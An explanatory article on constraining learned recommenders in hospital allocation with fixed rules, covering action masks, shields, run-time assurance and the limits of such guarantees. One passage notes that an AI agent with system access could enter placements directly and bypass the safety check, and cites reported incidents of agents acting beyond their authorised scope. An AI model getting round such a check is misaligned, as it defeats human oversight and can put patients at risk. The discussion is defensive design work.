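# Keeping learned recommenders within fixed allocation rules in hospitals and other high-stakes operations

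## How a learned recommender and a fixed allocation rule divide a decision

Hospitals and similar services decide many times a day who gets a bed, a slot in an operating theatre, a nurse's attention or a donated organ. Software that has learned from past records now makes suggestions for some of these decisions. One way to constrain this software is to use fixed written rules to determine which options are allowed, and have the learned model only rank or choose among them. Aldosari (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, traces medical software back to programs such as MYCIN, which ran on hand-written rules and proved hard to maintain and scale. Statistical models that adapt to data came later.

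Suppose a patient needs a monitored single room and five beds are free. A model scores each bed between 0 and 1 on how well the placement is likely to turn out.

| Bed | Model score | Room | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Shared, with monitor | No |
| B | 0.88 | Single, no monitor | No |
| C | 0.71 | Single, with monitor | Yes |
| D | 0.64 | Single, with monitor | Yes |
| E | 0.40 | Shared, no monitor | No |

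The system proposes C, which the model estimates to be 0.21 worse than A. A may score better because it is close to the nurses' station and earlier patients did well there, but the score does not reflect that this patient must not share a room.

### The terms

The model in the example is a *learned recommender*, a model trained on data that scores or proposes options for a decision. If the hospital let it choose the top-scoring option every time, it would be a *learned optimiser*, which picks the option with the highest value under an objective learned from data. It would then pick A. The single-room requirement is an *allocation rule*, a fixed, written condition on who may receive which resource that gives the same result whenever the inputs are the same. C and D make up the *permitted set*, the options that satisfy every allocation rule in the current situation.

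Real allocation rules are often simple. *Instance Generation for Patient-to-room Assignment and Admission Scheduling* (2025), which builds test problems from hospital data, counts an assignment of patients to rooms as feasible as long as no room holds more patients than it has beds and women and men have separate rooms.

The room rule is also a *hard constraint*, a condition that no output may break, whatever its score. A *soft constraint* lowers the score of an option that breaches it but leaves the option available. If the hospital had instead deducted 0.30 for each requirement that a bed fails, A would fall to 0.62 and B to 0.58. C would still win, so both designs would give the same result. But if the best suitable bed scored only 0.50 on another night, the patient would go into the shared room, because its reduced score would still be higher. If scores cannot exceed 1, a deduction larger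 than 1 would prevent this, but a system that adds up rewards over weeks may have no such limit. And if no suitable bed is free, a system with only soft constraints still returns an unsuitable one. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against writing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them away.

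Most hospital planning problems contain both hard and soft constraints. In *A hybrid solution approach for the Integrated Healthcare Timetabling Competition 2024* (2025), admission dates and the capacities of surgeons, rooms and theatres are hard constraints, while various patient and staff considerations are penalties in the objective. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), which draws on work with cars, aircraft and power grids, recommends hard constraints where a single breach would be catastrophic, and soft ones where the constraint expresses a preference or the system can recover from a breach. It also suggests using both on the same system, with penalties during training and a hard filter once the system runs.

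*Abstention* means that the system recommends no bed and passes the case to a person. It should abstain when the permitted set is empty or when the model's scores are too unreliable for the patient in question. For unreliable scores, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a model that withholds its decision when uncertainty exceeds a tolerance set by the user. The case then goes to a human expert, to a stronger model or back for more data. Abstention reduces the number of cases the system answers, but *READY or Not* (2026) notes that the system can make fewer errors among those it does answer.

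Ordinary code can easily detect an empty permitted set, but learned models have been bad at it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 50 planning tasks, some of which involved placing patients under ward and isolation requirements, and used a formal checker to judge every step. Ten of the tasks had no valid plan. The systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), but wrongly declared a solvable task impossible in only 1 of 1,440 attempts. The study tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 variants and deliberately excluded models trained for long reasoning, so the rate may well not hold for current systems. Still, the tested systems missed impossible tasks so much more often than they rejected solvable ones that it seems unwise to rely on the model to detect an empty set.

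### Reinforcement learning in outline

Many studies of hospital allocation use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the consequences of a sequence of decisions. Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, explain the vocabulary with a model, by Dai and Shi, of patients who wait in an emergency department because their proper ward is full. The *state* is the situation at the moment of decision: how many patients are in each queue, and who might go home soon. An *action* assigns waiting patients to wards, possibly to a ward that is not their own. The *reward* is a number that the system receives after each action, and here it has to balance the cost of putting patients on the wrong ward against the cost of making them wait. The *policy* is the function by which the system chooses an action in each state. Training looks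 for the policy with the highest expected total

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward that follows the first action and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A score that comes out of such training therefore includes the future. If the 0.71 for bed C were a score of this type, it would cover this patient's stay and also the cost of not having C for whoever arrives tomorrow.

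Trial and error on real patients is seldom acceptable, so most healthcare systems of this type learn from stored records or in a simulator. Zhao notes that records contain the least evidence about actions clinicians rarely took, and that a learned policy may recommend those actions.

Allocation rules are often part of how an action is defined, which makes them easy to miss. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025), a free operating theatre can stay idle or start the first *eligible* patient from one of several queues. The theatres choose in turn and each removes its patient from the list, so two theatres cannot choose the same person. The reward covers throughput, timeliness and overtime. *e-Health Strategy for Surgical Prioritization* lets the system choose any subset of the surgical waiting list that fits within capacity, and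 rewards a mixture of individual utility, fairness and efficiency. The system therefore cannot exceed capacity, but it can choose an unfair list if that list is efficient enough.

### Where the rule can act

A rule can act before the model scores anything. In the five-bed example, a short program would remove A, B and E, and the model would score only C and D. Sometimes a rule excludes whole groups of patients from the model. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (Cordier, 2025) uses records from five Swiss university hospitals to estimate which patients do better on an internal medicine ward and which on a surgical one, given how busy each ward is. The study excludes obstetrics, psychiatry and paediatrics, where strict clinical rules already determine the ward and there is no choice left for a model to inform.

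A rule can also act during the choice. The model scores all five beds, and the selection step skips the barred ones. Reinforcement learning systems usually do this with an *action mask*, a list of yes-or-no marks that sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. Here the list would be no, no, yes, yes, no.

The rule can also be applied after the model proposes an action. A separate component, called a *shield*, checks the proposal against the rules and can block or replace it. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) distinguishes a mask, which filters the options in every state, from a shield, which corrects an action only when it breaks a rule. The terms are not quite settled, though. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) also describes a "pre-shield",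 which filters out impermissible actions before the choice, much as a mask does.

When a shield checks the model's proposal afterwards, much depends on what replaces a blocked proposal. The shield may fall back on a safe default, which might keep the patient in the emergency department until a bed manager steps in, even though C is free. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making* also describes a version in which the shield receives the model's full ranking and takes the highest permitted entry. That shield would reject A and B and choose C. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds the option of substituting the closest safe action, which suits steering angles better than hospital beds.

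So all three positions can lead to C, and the choice among them depends on their side effects. Filtering before scoring saves computation, but it can change the scores if the model rates each bed relative to the others available. Checking afterwards records how often the model proposed something forbidden, which a hospital would probably want to know.

### What makes an allocation high-stakes

Hospital beds are limited, whereas many viewers can watch the same film, and a bad film recommendation wastes an evening. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) treats scarcity as the defining feature of healthcare decisions: giving a resource to one patient denies it to another, and a missed treatment window does not come back.

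The patient who loses out is usually not considered in the decision, because the model's input for the present patient does not include whoever needs bed C an hour later. *Integrated Surgical Scheduling with Weekend Bed Occupancy Management* (2026) treats free beds as a hard constraint on the operating schedule and often its main bottleneck, so placing a patient on a ward can force another department to cancel an operation. The number of usable beds also depends on staffing, because fewer nurses and doctors work at weekends and a ward that fills every physical bed may then be unable to care properly for its patients. Patients already on the ward are affected too, as Cordier cites evidence that mortality rises on crowded wards, where nurses have less time for each patient.

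A model also applies any prejudice it has learned to every similar patient at every site that runs it, whereas a bed manager's prejudice affects one shift. Zhao notes that a decision of low risk to each individual can still produce inequity across a population if the same people are turned down repeatedly. The training data can increase the inequity. When a group receives less, the records show less benefit for that group, and a model trained on those records can then recommend giving it even less.

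### The model as an estimator of utility

Ferzana's preprint offers a tidy account of what the learned part contributes under scarcity. The hospital faces an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no decisions and explicit constraints:

maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢⱼ · E[u(pᵢ, rⱼ)], subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼ ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

Here πᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i receives resource j and 0 otherwise, and Cⱼ is the number of units available. The utility u(pᵢ, rⱼ) is the health that patient i gains from having resource j compared with not having it. Nobody can observe u directly, so a model estimates it from the patient's data xᵢ as f(xᵢ, rⱼ). On this view, the model estimates utility and the optimisation makes the allocation. Ferzana writes only capacity limits into the problem, but eligibility rules are just as easy to add by setting πᵢⱼ to 0 wherever a rule bars patient i from resource j.

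Better prediction therefore helps only when it changes who gets what. In the example, a new model that scored bed A at 0.97 would not help the patient, but one that correctly scored bed D above bed C would. Risk is also the wrong thing to estimate, because the patient in greatest danger may gain little from a monitored bed.

Ferzana illustrates this with a simulation of 500 patients who compete for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. With equally accurate predictions, allocation by estimated gain produced 18–25% more utility than giving resources to everyone above a risk threshold until the resources ran out. This figure deserves little weight because the patients are synthetic and the winning method ranks them by much the same quantity that the simulation uses to measure utility. Estimating gain in a real hospital also requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, which is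 far harder than predicting risk.

### When the score is itself the rule

In the bed example, the model works within rules that other people wrote. Organ allocation has the same two steps, but its ranking can itself be a rule. The OPTN (2012), the network that sets organ allocation policy in the United States, described a computer system that eliminates candidates whose size or blood type does not match the donor's and then ranks the rest. UNOS's *How we match organs* says that volunteer committees of professionals, recipients and donor families draft the policies, and programmers write them into the matching system. OPTN policy also defines a composite allocation score from 0 to 100, which combines scores for separate goals. This score determines the order of offers, with no further allocation rule applied after it.

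Britain has gone further by basing the order on a statistical prediction. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, introduced in 2018, livers go to the patients with the greatest predicted benefit. Before that, the local transplant centre had the first offer and chose by blood group, size and need, which meant the sickest suitable patient. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues fitted two models to registry data, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The Transplant Benefit Score, as NHS Blood and Transplant explained it to clinicians, is the difference between the areas under the two predicted survival curves. Each area is the expected time alive within the period the curve covers, so a patient expected to live one year on the list and four with this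 particular liver has a benefit of three years. This benefit is an estimate of Ferzana's u, and the scheme uses it directly to decide who receives the offer.

Fixed rules still limit where the score applies, though it determines the order for most adults on the main list. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. The British Liver Trust explains that children and people with sudden liver failure are on separate lists.

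The two arrangements differ in the effect of an error or a change in the model. Both are deterministic, since between updates the benefit score also gives the same answer for the same inputs, as an allocation rule should. But retraining the bed model could put D ahead of C and could never bring back A, whereas retraining the liver model changes the allocation rule itself. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion in the scheme's monitoring committee, it changed the models for patients without cancer by setting the weight of one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero, although the factor had been statistically significant. Either update could change a patient's place in the order even if nothing about the patient had changed.

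## The safety argument: what a fixed rule guarantees and what it assumes

The case for fixed rules rests on a short piece of logic. Write s for the situation at the moment of decision, P(s) for the permitted set in that situation, and h(s, a) for the harm that follows if the hospital takes option a. If every option in P(s) has harm of at most H, and the system only ever outputs options from P(s), then

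h(s, output) ≤ H in every situation s.

The output meets the limit because it belongs to a set whose members all meet the limit. This proof does not use the model's scores, so the limit holds even if the model was badly trained, built on another hospital's records, or tampered with.

Suppose that putting an infectious patient in a shared room counts as harm 100, and that no permitted bed has harm above 5. A model without rules picks the shared room in 1% of cases, so average harm is at most 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, only 0.95 above the limit with a rule. Then a new wing opens, the mix of patients changes, and the same model picks the shared room half the time. Average harm can now reach 52.5. If a rule restricts the model to permitted beds, each placement has harm of at most 5 both before and after the change, and so the average also stays at or below 5.

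But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time, and a model that picks the worst permitted bed every time still satisfies it. Small harms add up, so 1,000 placements at harm 5 do as much damage as 50 forbidden ones. The same group of patients could get the worst permitted bed week after week, with each decision within the limit.

Fixed rules are appealing largely because the hospital can establish the bound by checking the rules and the code that applies them, without checking the model. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this work gets no harder as the model grows more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the model changes.

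### The engineering precedent

Control engineers used this argument long before anyone applied it to hospital beds. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wrote about dependable industrial software in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). According to Crenshaw (2008), the design in Lui Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) switches between a high-performance controller and a simpler one that engineers can trust, and so keeps the features of the first and the safety of the second. This design is known as the *Simplex architecture*.

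Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose we have a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine, where it can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any. A small verified routine then checks that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The list therefore ends up correctly sorted whatever the fast program does, and Sha adds that the "program" could even be a person sorting by hand.

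In one of Sha's examples, a hospital patient can press a button after major surgery to get more morphine from an infusion pump. Too much morphine can kill, and nobody can verify that a patient in pain will use the button safely, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

Sorting is an easy case because a program can check the answer. In a control system, engineers often can't tell whether a command is correct, but they can check whether the simple controller could recover from the resulting state. Sha's policy is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without proof that they are correct. The Boeing 777 has its own elaborate control software and a second controller based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The elaborate software should keep the aircraft within the range that the older laws can handle.

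Aviation engineers call the general method *run-time assurance*. A monitor checks the system while it runs, and a backup replaces or changes a command when safety requires it. Hobbs and colleagues open with a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision system, which the Air Force had introduced less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not assess how well the student was flying.

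The same design appears in an international document on safety engineering, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*. TR 5469 classifies AI technology by how far engineers can assure it with known methods, and classifies uses by how much the AI can affect a safety function. For the class of technology that is hardest to assure, it identifies no adequate method at most levels of use. The exception is Level D, where the AI is outside the safety function and the design keeps it from affecting that function. At that level, the ordinary methods of safety engineering apply whatever the AI is, and the model may even keep learning in operation.

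TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, so it applies to bed allocation only by analogy. A follow-on specification, TS 22440, is to contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice from the German standards body DIN, includes in its scope non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe. The comment period on a draft of the volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

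### Four conditions

A hospital is a much less tidy place than a sorting program, and the bound depends on four conditions that can fail there.

**The rules must cover the serious harms.** H is the worst harm among the options the rules permit, including harms nobody thought of. If the rules cover infection and monitoring but omit a patient's need for a bed that can carry 250 kg, H must account for the harm from a bed collapsing. Real rule sets have had similar gaps.

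A harm that comes later is easier to miss. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that obey the rules now from the smaller group of states from which the system can go on obeying them. Suppose a car is 8 metres from a wall and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2, so it can stop in time from any speed up to 4 metres per second. At 5 metres per second it needs 12.5 metres, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall, even though it still complies with a rule against hitting it.

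A hospital can get into the same position with its last isolation room. At three o'clock the rules allow the room to go to a patient who would prefer it but doesn't need it, and at four a patient with tuberculosis arrives. A better rule would keep one room in reserve, although any reserve can run out. This part of the method is less developed even in engineering. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the rest of the journey feasible.

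**The inputs to the rules must be correct.** The rule checks the patient's record. If an infectious patient's record lacks an infection flag, the rule will let the model choose the shared room. Suppose this happens to 1% of patients and the model picks the shared room for all of them. Average harm can then reach 5.95, the same as with no rule and a model that was wrong 1% of the time.

Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in aircraft, where a guarantee derived from a mathematical model is invalid if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model. They address this by making the guarantee hold across the whole range of uncertainty. For a hospital, that could mean treating every patient with an unknown infection status as infectious until a test comes back. This would restore the bound when flags are missing, but it would require many more single rooms and would not help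 when flags are present but wrong.

**The model must have no way round the check.** Sha lists this among the properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one. A bypass is easy to prevent when the model returns five numbers to a program somebody else controls. It is harder to prevent when the model is an AI agent with a login to the bed-management system, because the agent may be able to enter a placement directly without triggering the check. In 2026 AI developers disclosed several incidents in which agents acted outside their authorised scope. It is probably safest to let only the checking program write placements, and to run the model in the kind of isolated environment that TR 5469 mentions under Level D.

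People can bypass the check too. Hobbs and colleagues say designers must consider the ability to turn a safety system off, and ward staff under pressure will use any override they have. The bound does not cover overrides, though an override may well be right for the patient.

**The permitted set must not be empty.** If no bed satisfies the rules, the guarantee that every permitted bed has harm of at most 5 is still true, but it is useless because there are no permitted beds and the patient still has to go somewhere. TR 5469 gives switching the power off as an example of a safe fallback, which is possible for many machines but not for a hospital. If the fallback is to wait in the emergency department, and waiting carries harm of up to 20, then H for the whole system is 20.

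Sha also requires the fallback to work in time. If the fallback is a bed manager who takes forty minutes to answer, the estimate of harm should include any harm caused by that delay.

### Limits that hold only on average

Not every safety limit in reinforcement learning applies to each decision. A *Markov decision process* is the formal name for the set-up of states, actions and rewards described earlier, when what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a budget for some cost:

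maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ], subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ is the cost at that step, γ is the discount factor as before, E is the expected value, and d is the budget. If the cost is 1 when a decision breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, the designer can set the budget so that breaches average at most 1% of decisions. Penalties added during training can, at best, limit the average rate of breaches in this way.

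Over 10,000 bed assignments, a 1% limit allows an expected 100 breaches. If each causes 100 units of harm, forbidden placements cause an expected 10,000 units in total, while a hard rule that meets its four conditions would allow none. If breaches are independent, their actual number varies with a standard deviation of about 10, so 115 breaches in one year would not prove that the policy had exceeded its limit.

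The limit also doesn't control which patients the breaches affect. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 patients need isolation. A policy could put half of them in shared rooms, follow the rule for everyone else, and keep the overall breach rate at 1%. Optimisation may well produce such a policy, because the policy gains most by breaking the rule where following it would reduce reward the most.

In principle a hospital could demand a much lower average breach rate. Commercial aviation works with probabilities of one in a billion, as Hobbs and colleagues note. But it is hard to show that a learned model meets such a figure. If a model makes 10,000 test assignments without a breach, the usual 95% upper limit on its breach rate is about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take roughly three billion assignments without a breach. According to TR 5469, statistical testing gives a confidence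 interval for a model's errors but no hard upper bound. The interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data the system meets in use. An average limit therefore suits overtime better than organ matching.

### What can still go wrong inside the permitted set

Suppose all four conditions hold. The model still chooses among the permitted options, and it chooses partly on its own mistakes.

If ten permitted beds are all truly worth 0.70 to the patient, and the model scores each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, the bed with the highest score is the one with the largest error. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the model scores that bed at about 0.85 on average and overrates it by about 0.15. With three beds, the model overrates the top one by about 0.08, because the largest of three draws averages 0.85. This effect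 is called the *optimiser's curse*. It doesn't harm the patient here, because the beds are equally good, but a hospital that added up the scores would overestimate the total benefit. When the beds differ, a worse one can get the highest score because the model overrates it. Zhao's point about rarely used actions adds to the problem, since errors are likely to be largest where there are the fewest records.

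The rule caps the harm of a lucky error at H, and it usually leaves fewer candidates, which reduces the overrating. It cannot eliminate the overrating while two or more options remain.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, ran into the same problem when they studied systems that answer only when a prediction looks reliable. To certify that the answers were accurate enough in each of several groups, they had to decide which groups to merge. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates raised the share of cases covered by a certificate by 0.157 over a simple method that balanced the groups by size. A planner that chose the grouping that looked best on estimates gained only 0.005. When they built the candidate groupings on one part of the data and chose among them on another, the gain was 0.060. Choosing on fresh data looks like a partial remedy, though the median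 gain from the split was zero against a stronger baseline, and Priye and colleagues do not attribute the whole shortfall to the optimiser's curse.

Another objection is that an optimiser will run at whatever limit it is given. Say the rule allows at most six patients per nurse, and the model earns reward for every admission. Shift managers used to average five and went to six on bad nights, but the model goes to six every night. The hospital judged six to be safe based on records of those few bad nights, when everybody knew relief was coming in the morning, so those records don't establish that six is safe every night.

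The answer is to estimate H for constant operation at the limit, and to set the limit some way inside the point of real danger. Run-time assurance similarly triggers the backup before the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region. But a tight limit can make the model pointless. TR 5469 warns that simple limits may restrict a learned component so much that it just mimics the limiter. For example, if the model recommends seven patients per nurse every night and the limit reduces this to six, a program that always outputs six could replace it.

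A fixed rule can also select many of the wrong patients even when few of its inputs are wrong. *Acuity* is a code for how ill a patient is or how much nursing the patient needs, and a rule might reserve monitored beds for patients with a high code. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have high acuity and their records show it. If staff wrongly give the high code to 2% of the other 950, another 19 patients qualify. Of the 69 who then pass the rule, 28% should not have.

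A model that ranks these 69 by expected outcome may then put the miscoded ones near the top, because they are healthier than their code implies and tend to do well. The model's results would then benefit from the error, even though no one designed it to do this. The error rate may also rise once staff notice that a higher code gets a patient a bed sooner. A hospital can reduce the problem by checking the code against measurements such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, and by auditing placements in which a single field decided eligibility. Neither step removes every error, and the bound is reliable only to the extent that the record is accurate.

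It would be a mistake to install a poor model and rely on the rules to catch its errors. Hobbs and colleagues state that run-time assurance is meant to add confidence, and that designers still need some confidence in the component it supervises.

### What strictness costs

A rule leads to a worse result whenever it excludes the best option. In the five-bed example, the estimated loss was 0.21, the difference between the model's scores for beds A and C. The true loss may be smaller, because A's score was the highest of the five and therefore the most likely to be inflated. The loss is largest when the rules exclude every option and the system has to abstain.

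Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, work out how this cost changes as a filter gets stricter. Their system suggests leisure outings, and the value of an outing is the enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. One version recommends an outing only if the estimated probability that it is worth the trip exceeds a threshold. If nothing passes, the system abstains and people choose for themselves. Average welfare at threshold θ is

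U(θ) = p(θ)μ(θ) + (1 − p(θ))U₀

where p(θ) is the share of cases that still get a recommendation, μ(θ) is the average value of those recommendations, and U₀ is the average value of what people choose on their own. The following figures are invented to show the effect, with U₀ set at 0.50.

| Filter | p | μ | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
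| Strict | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

Tightening the filter raises μ, which benefits everyone who still gets a recommendation. It also lowers p, and each person who loses a recommendation loses μ − U₀ on average. Welfare rises at first, because almost nobody loses a recommendation, but falls back towards U₀ when the filter is so strict that almost nobody gets one. Uğurel and Yabe prove that welfare peaks at exactly one threshold between these extremes, assuming that unfiltered recommendations beat people's own choices and that the remaining uncertainty is normally distributed.

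They then simulated 250 travellers in an artificial city over 60 days. Average welfare was 0.052 with no recommendations and 0.089 with unfiltered ones. It peaked at 0.214 at a threshold of 0.3 and again at 0.231 at 0.6, then declined, and from 0.9 upwards the system withheld every recommendation. The proof predicts only one peak, but the difference between these two is smaller than the variation across the five runs, so the second may be noise. The simulation also differs from the proof in that its unfiltered system abstained in a third of cases, whereas the proof assumes that it never does. The rise and fall in welfare seems credible, but the single peak is less certain.

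The result concerns a threshold that designers are free to tune for average welfare. In hospitals, it is therefore more relevant to how confident a model must be before it recommends a bed than to a blood-group rule, which nobody should tune that way. For bed recommendations, U₀ is the value of what the bed manager decides without the model. The formula treats U₀ as fixed, but a stricter filter leaves the manager with more cases and less time for each. If the manager is already busy, the best threshold is probably looser than the formula implies.

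Stricter rules also require more test data. A hospital might let the model recommend beds only for patient groups in which tests show it is right at least 90% of the time. Priye and colleagues calculate how many test cases this takes. They certify a group only if an upper confidence limit on the model's error rate is at most 10%, and they allow at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is wrong. If the model's true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 cases to have an 80% chance of being certified. With fifty groups, each needs 450, because the 5% allowance has to cover all of them together.

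The number of cases needed depends far more on the margin between the true error rate and the limit than on the number of groups. With fifty groups and a true error rate of 9%, each group needs 13,407 cases. The model is within the limit in every group, but the hospital may never collect enough cases to show it. Smaller groups will wait longest for a certificate. If a hospital sees 30 patients a year who need both isolation and dialysis, collecting 450 cases will take 15 years, and until then a bed manager will have to place these patients without the model.

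## Keeping a single recommendation within the permitted set

An *eligibility filter*, which removes the forbidden beds in advance, suits a model that scores beds one at a time. Many reinforcement learning systems instead use a neural network that scores all the options together. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) that such a network has a fixed number of outputs. On a ward with thirty beds, it returns thirty numbers for every patient, including those for occupied or forbidden beds. The usual solution is to leave the network unchanged and mask its output.

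### How a mask changes the probabilities

A network of this kind gives each option a a raw score z(a), which can be any number. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ_b exp(z(b))

If three beds score 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. An action mask adds a factor m(a), which is 1 if the rules permit option a and 0 if they don't:

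π_m(a) = m(a) exp(z(a)) / Σ_b m(b) exp(z(b))

If the rules bar the first bed, the probabilities become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The second bed is still 2.718 times as likely as the third, so the mask has not changed the relative probabilities of the permitted beds. Programmers usually get the same result by setting the forbidden bed's score to minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

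The system needs probabilities mainly during training, when it has to try different beds to find out which work well. Once it is in use, a hospital can take the permitted bed with the highest score.

### Rejecting forbidden proposals

Masking requires checking every option, which takes too long when there are many options and each one is slow to check. Chen, Karunasena and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem in a simulated city where the system moves emergency vehicles between districts. A vehicle can move only to a neighbouring district, and the vehicles must stay close enough to work together. It is easy to check whether one arrangement obeys these rules but hard to list all the arrangements that do.

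The system draws a batch of proposals from the model, discards those that break a rule, and picks one of the rest at random. In the largest version of the city, this took 64 checks per decision, compared with 1,000 for a full mask. Each permitted option has the same probability of being picked as it would under a mask. In the three-bed example above, discarding every draw of the first bed gives the second a probability of 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.090) = 0.731.

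But a batch can contain no permitted proposals. If permitted options make up 10% of the model's probability, 64 independent draws all fail about 0.1% of the time. If they make up 1%, all 64 fail 53% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training slows down when few actions are valid, and that the program may crash if a batch has none. A hospital would have this problem on its fullest days. A batch with no permitted proposals doesn't prove that every bed is forbidden, so the program should check all the beds before it reports that none is permitted.

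### Checking the final choice

If a shield replaces a forbidden bed with the highest-scoring permitted one, a system that always proposes the top-scoring bed gives the same result with a shield as with a mask. If the shield instead substitutes a fixed default bed, the results differ. In this table, the default is the third bed, and the system samples its proposals from the model's probabilities.

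| | Bed 1 (forbidden) | Bed 2 | Bed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mask, or rejection | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Shield with bed 3 as default | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 |

All the probability that the model gave to the forbidden bed goes to the default bed, even though the model rated the default lowest. The output is permitted, but the model influences it less than the hospital might think.

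A shield has the advantage of needing only the proposal, not the scores behind it, so it works with a product from an outside supplier or a language model that answers in text. In *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play chess with the allowed moves listed in the prompt, and a program checked whether each answer was on the list. A model can still give an answer that isn't on the list, so in a hospital the guarantee would have to come from the program that checks each answer and blocks any that isn't permitted.

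### When there is more than one rule

Patients usually have to satisfy several rules at once, and Stappert and colleagues define two ways to combine masks. *Conjunction* permits an option only if every mask permits it. *Priority* applies only the first mask if it forbids anything in the current situation, and otherwise applies the second.

In the five-bed example, the patient needs a single room and a monitor. The room rule permits B, C and D, and the monitor rule permits A, C and D. Conjunction leaves C and D, and the model picks C, which scores 0.71. If the room rule has priority instead, the system ignores the monitor rule because the room rule forbids A and E. B then becomes available, and the model picks it because it scores 0.88, so the patient gets a single room with no monitor.

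A recommendation should therefore have to satisfy every rule that protects patients. Ranking rules by priority makes more sense for rules of thumb, which Stappert and colleagues encode as masks in simulated factories and warehouses. For example, a mask can restrict an order to quantities close to the result of a standard formula.

Requiring every rule at once can leave no permitted option, since each added rule can only shrink the permitted set. A hospital might reasonably decide in advance which rules to drop if that happens. It could require all the rules first, then drop the preference for a bed near the patient's own specialty, and never drop infection control. This also ranks the rules, but the lower ones lapse only when the system can't satisfy them all.

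### Masks in training

A hospital can train the model with the mask in place or add the mask only when the system goes live. The mask blocks every forbidden bed in both cases, but the model learns different things.

A common training method, *policy gradient*, raises the scores of choices that led to high rewards. When the system picks option a, the method changes each score z(b) in proportion to the reward multiplied by

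1 − π(b) if b = a, and −π(b) otherwise.

Suppose the system picks the second of the three beds and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, training changes the three beds' scores in the proportions −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. With the first bed masked, the proportions are 0, +0.269 and −0.269. The forbidden bed's score does not change because its probability is 0. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gave the theoretical justification for training with a mask, which was already common in strategy games.

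The system has to account for the mask when it updates as well as when it chooses. Chen and colleagues tested a system that rejected forbidden proposals but trained as though it had rejected none, and the number of valid proposals per batch fell rapidly. They don't explain the fall, but one likely reason is that when a permitted option does badly, the uncorrected update moves some of that option's probability to forbidden ones. Their corrected formula subtracts a term that cancels this transfer.

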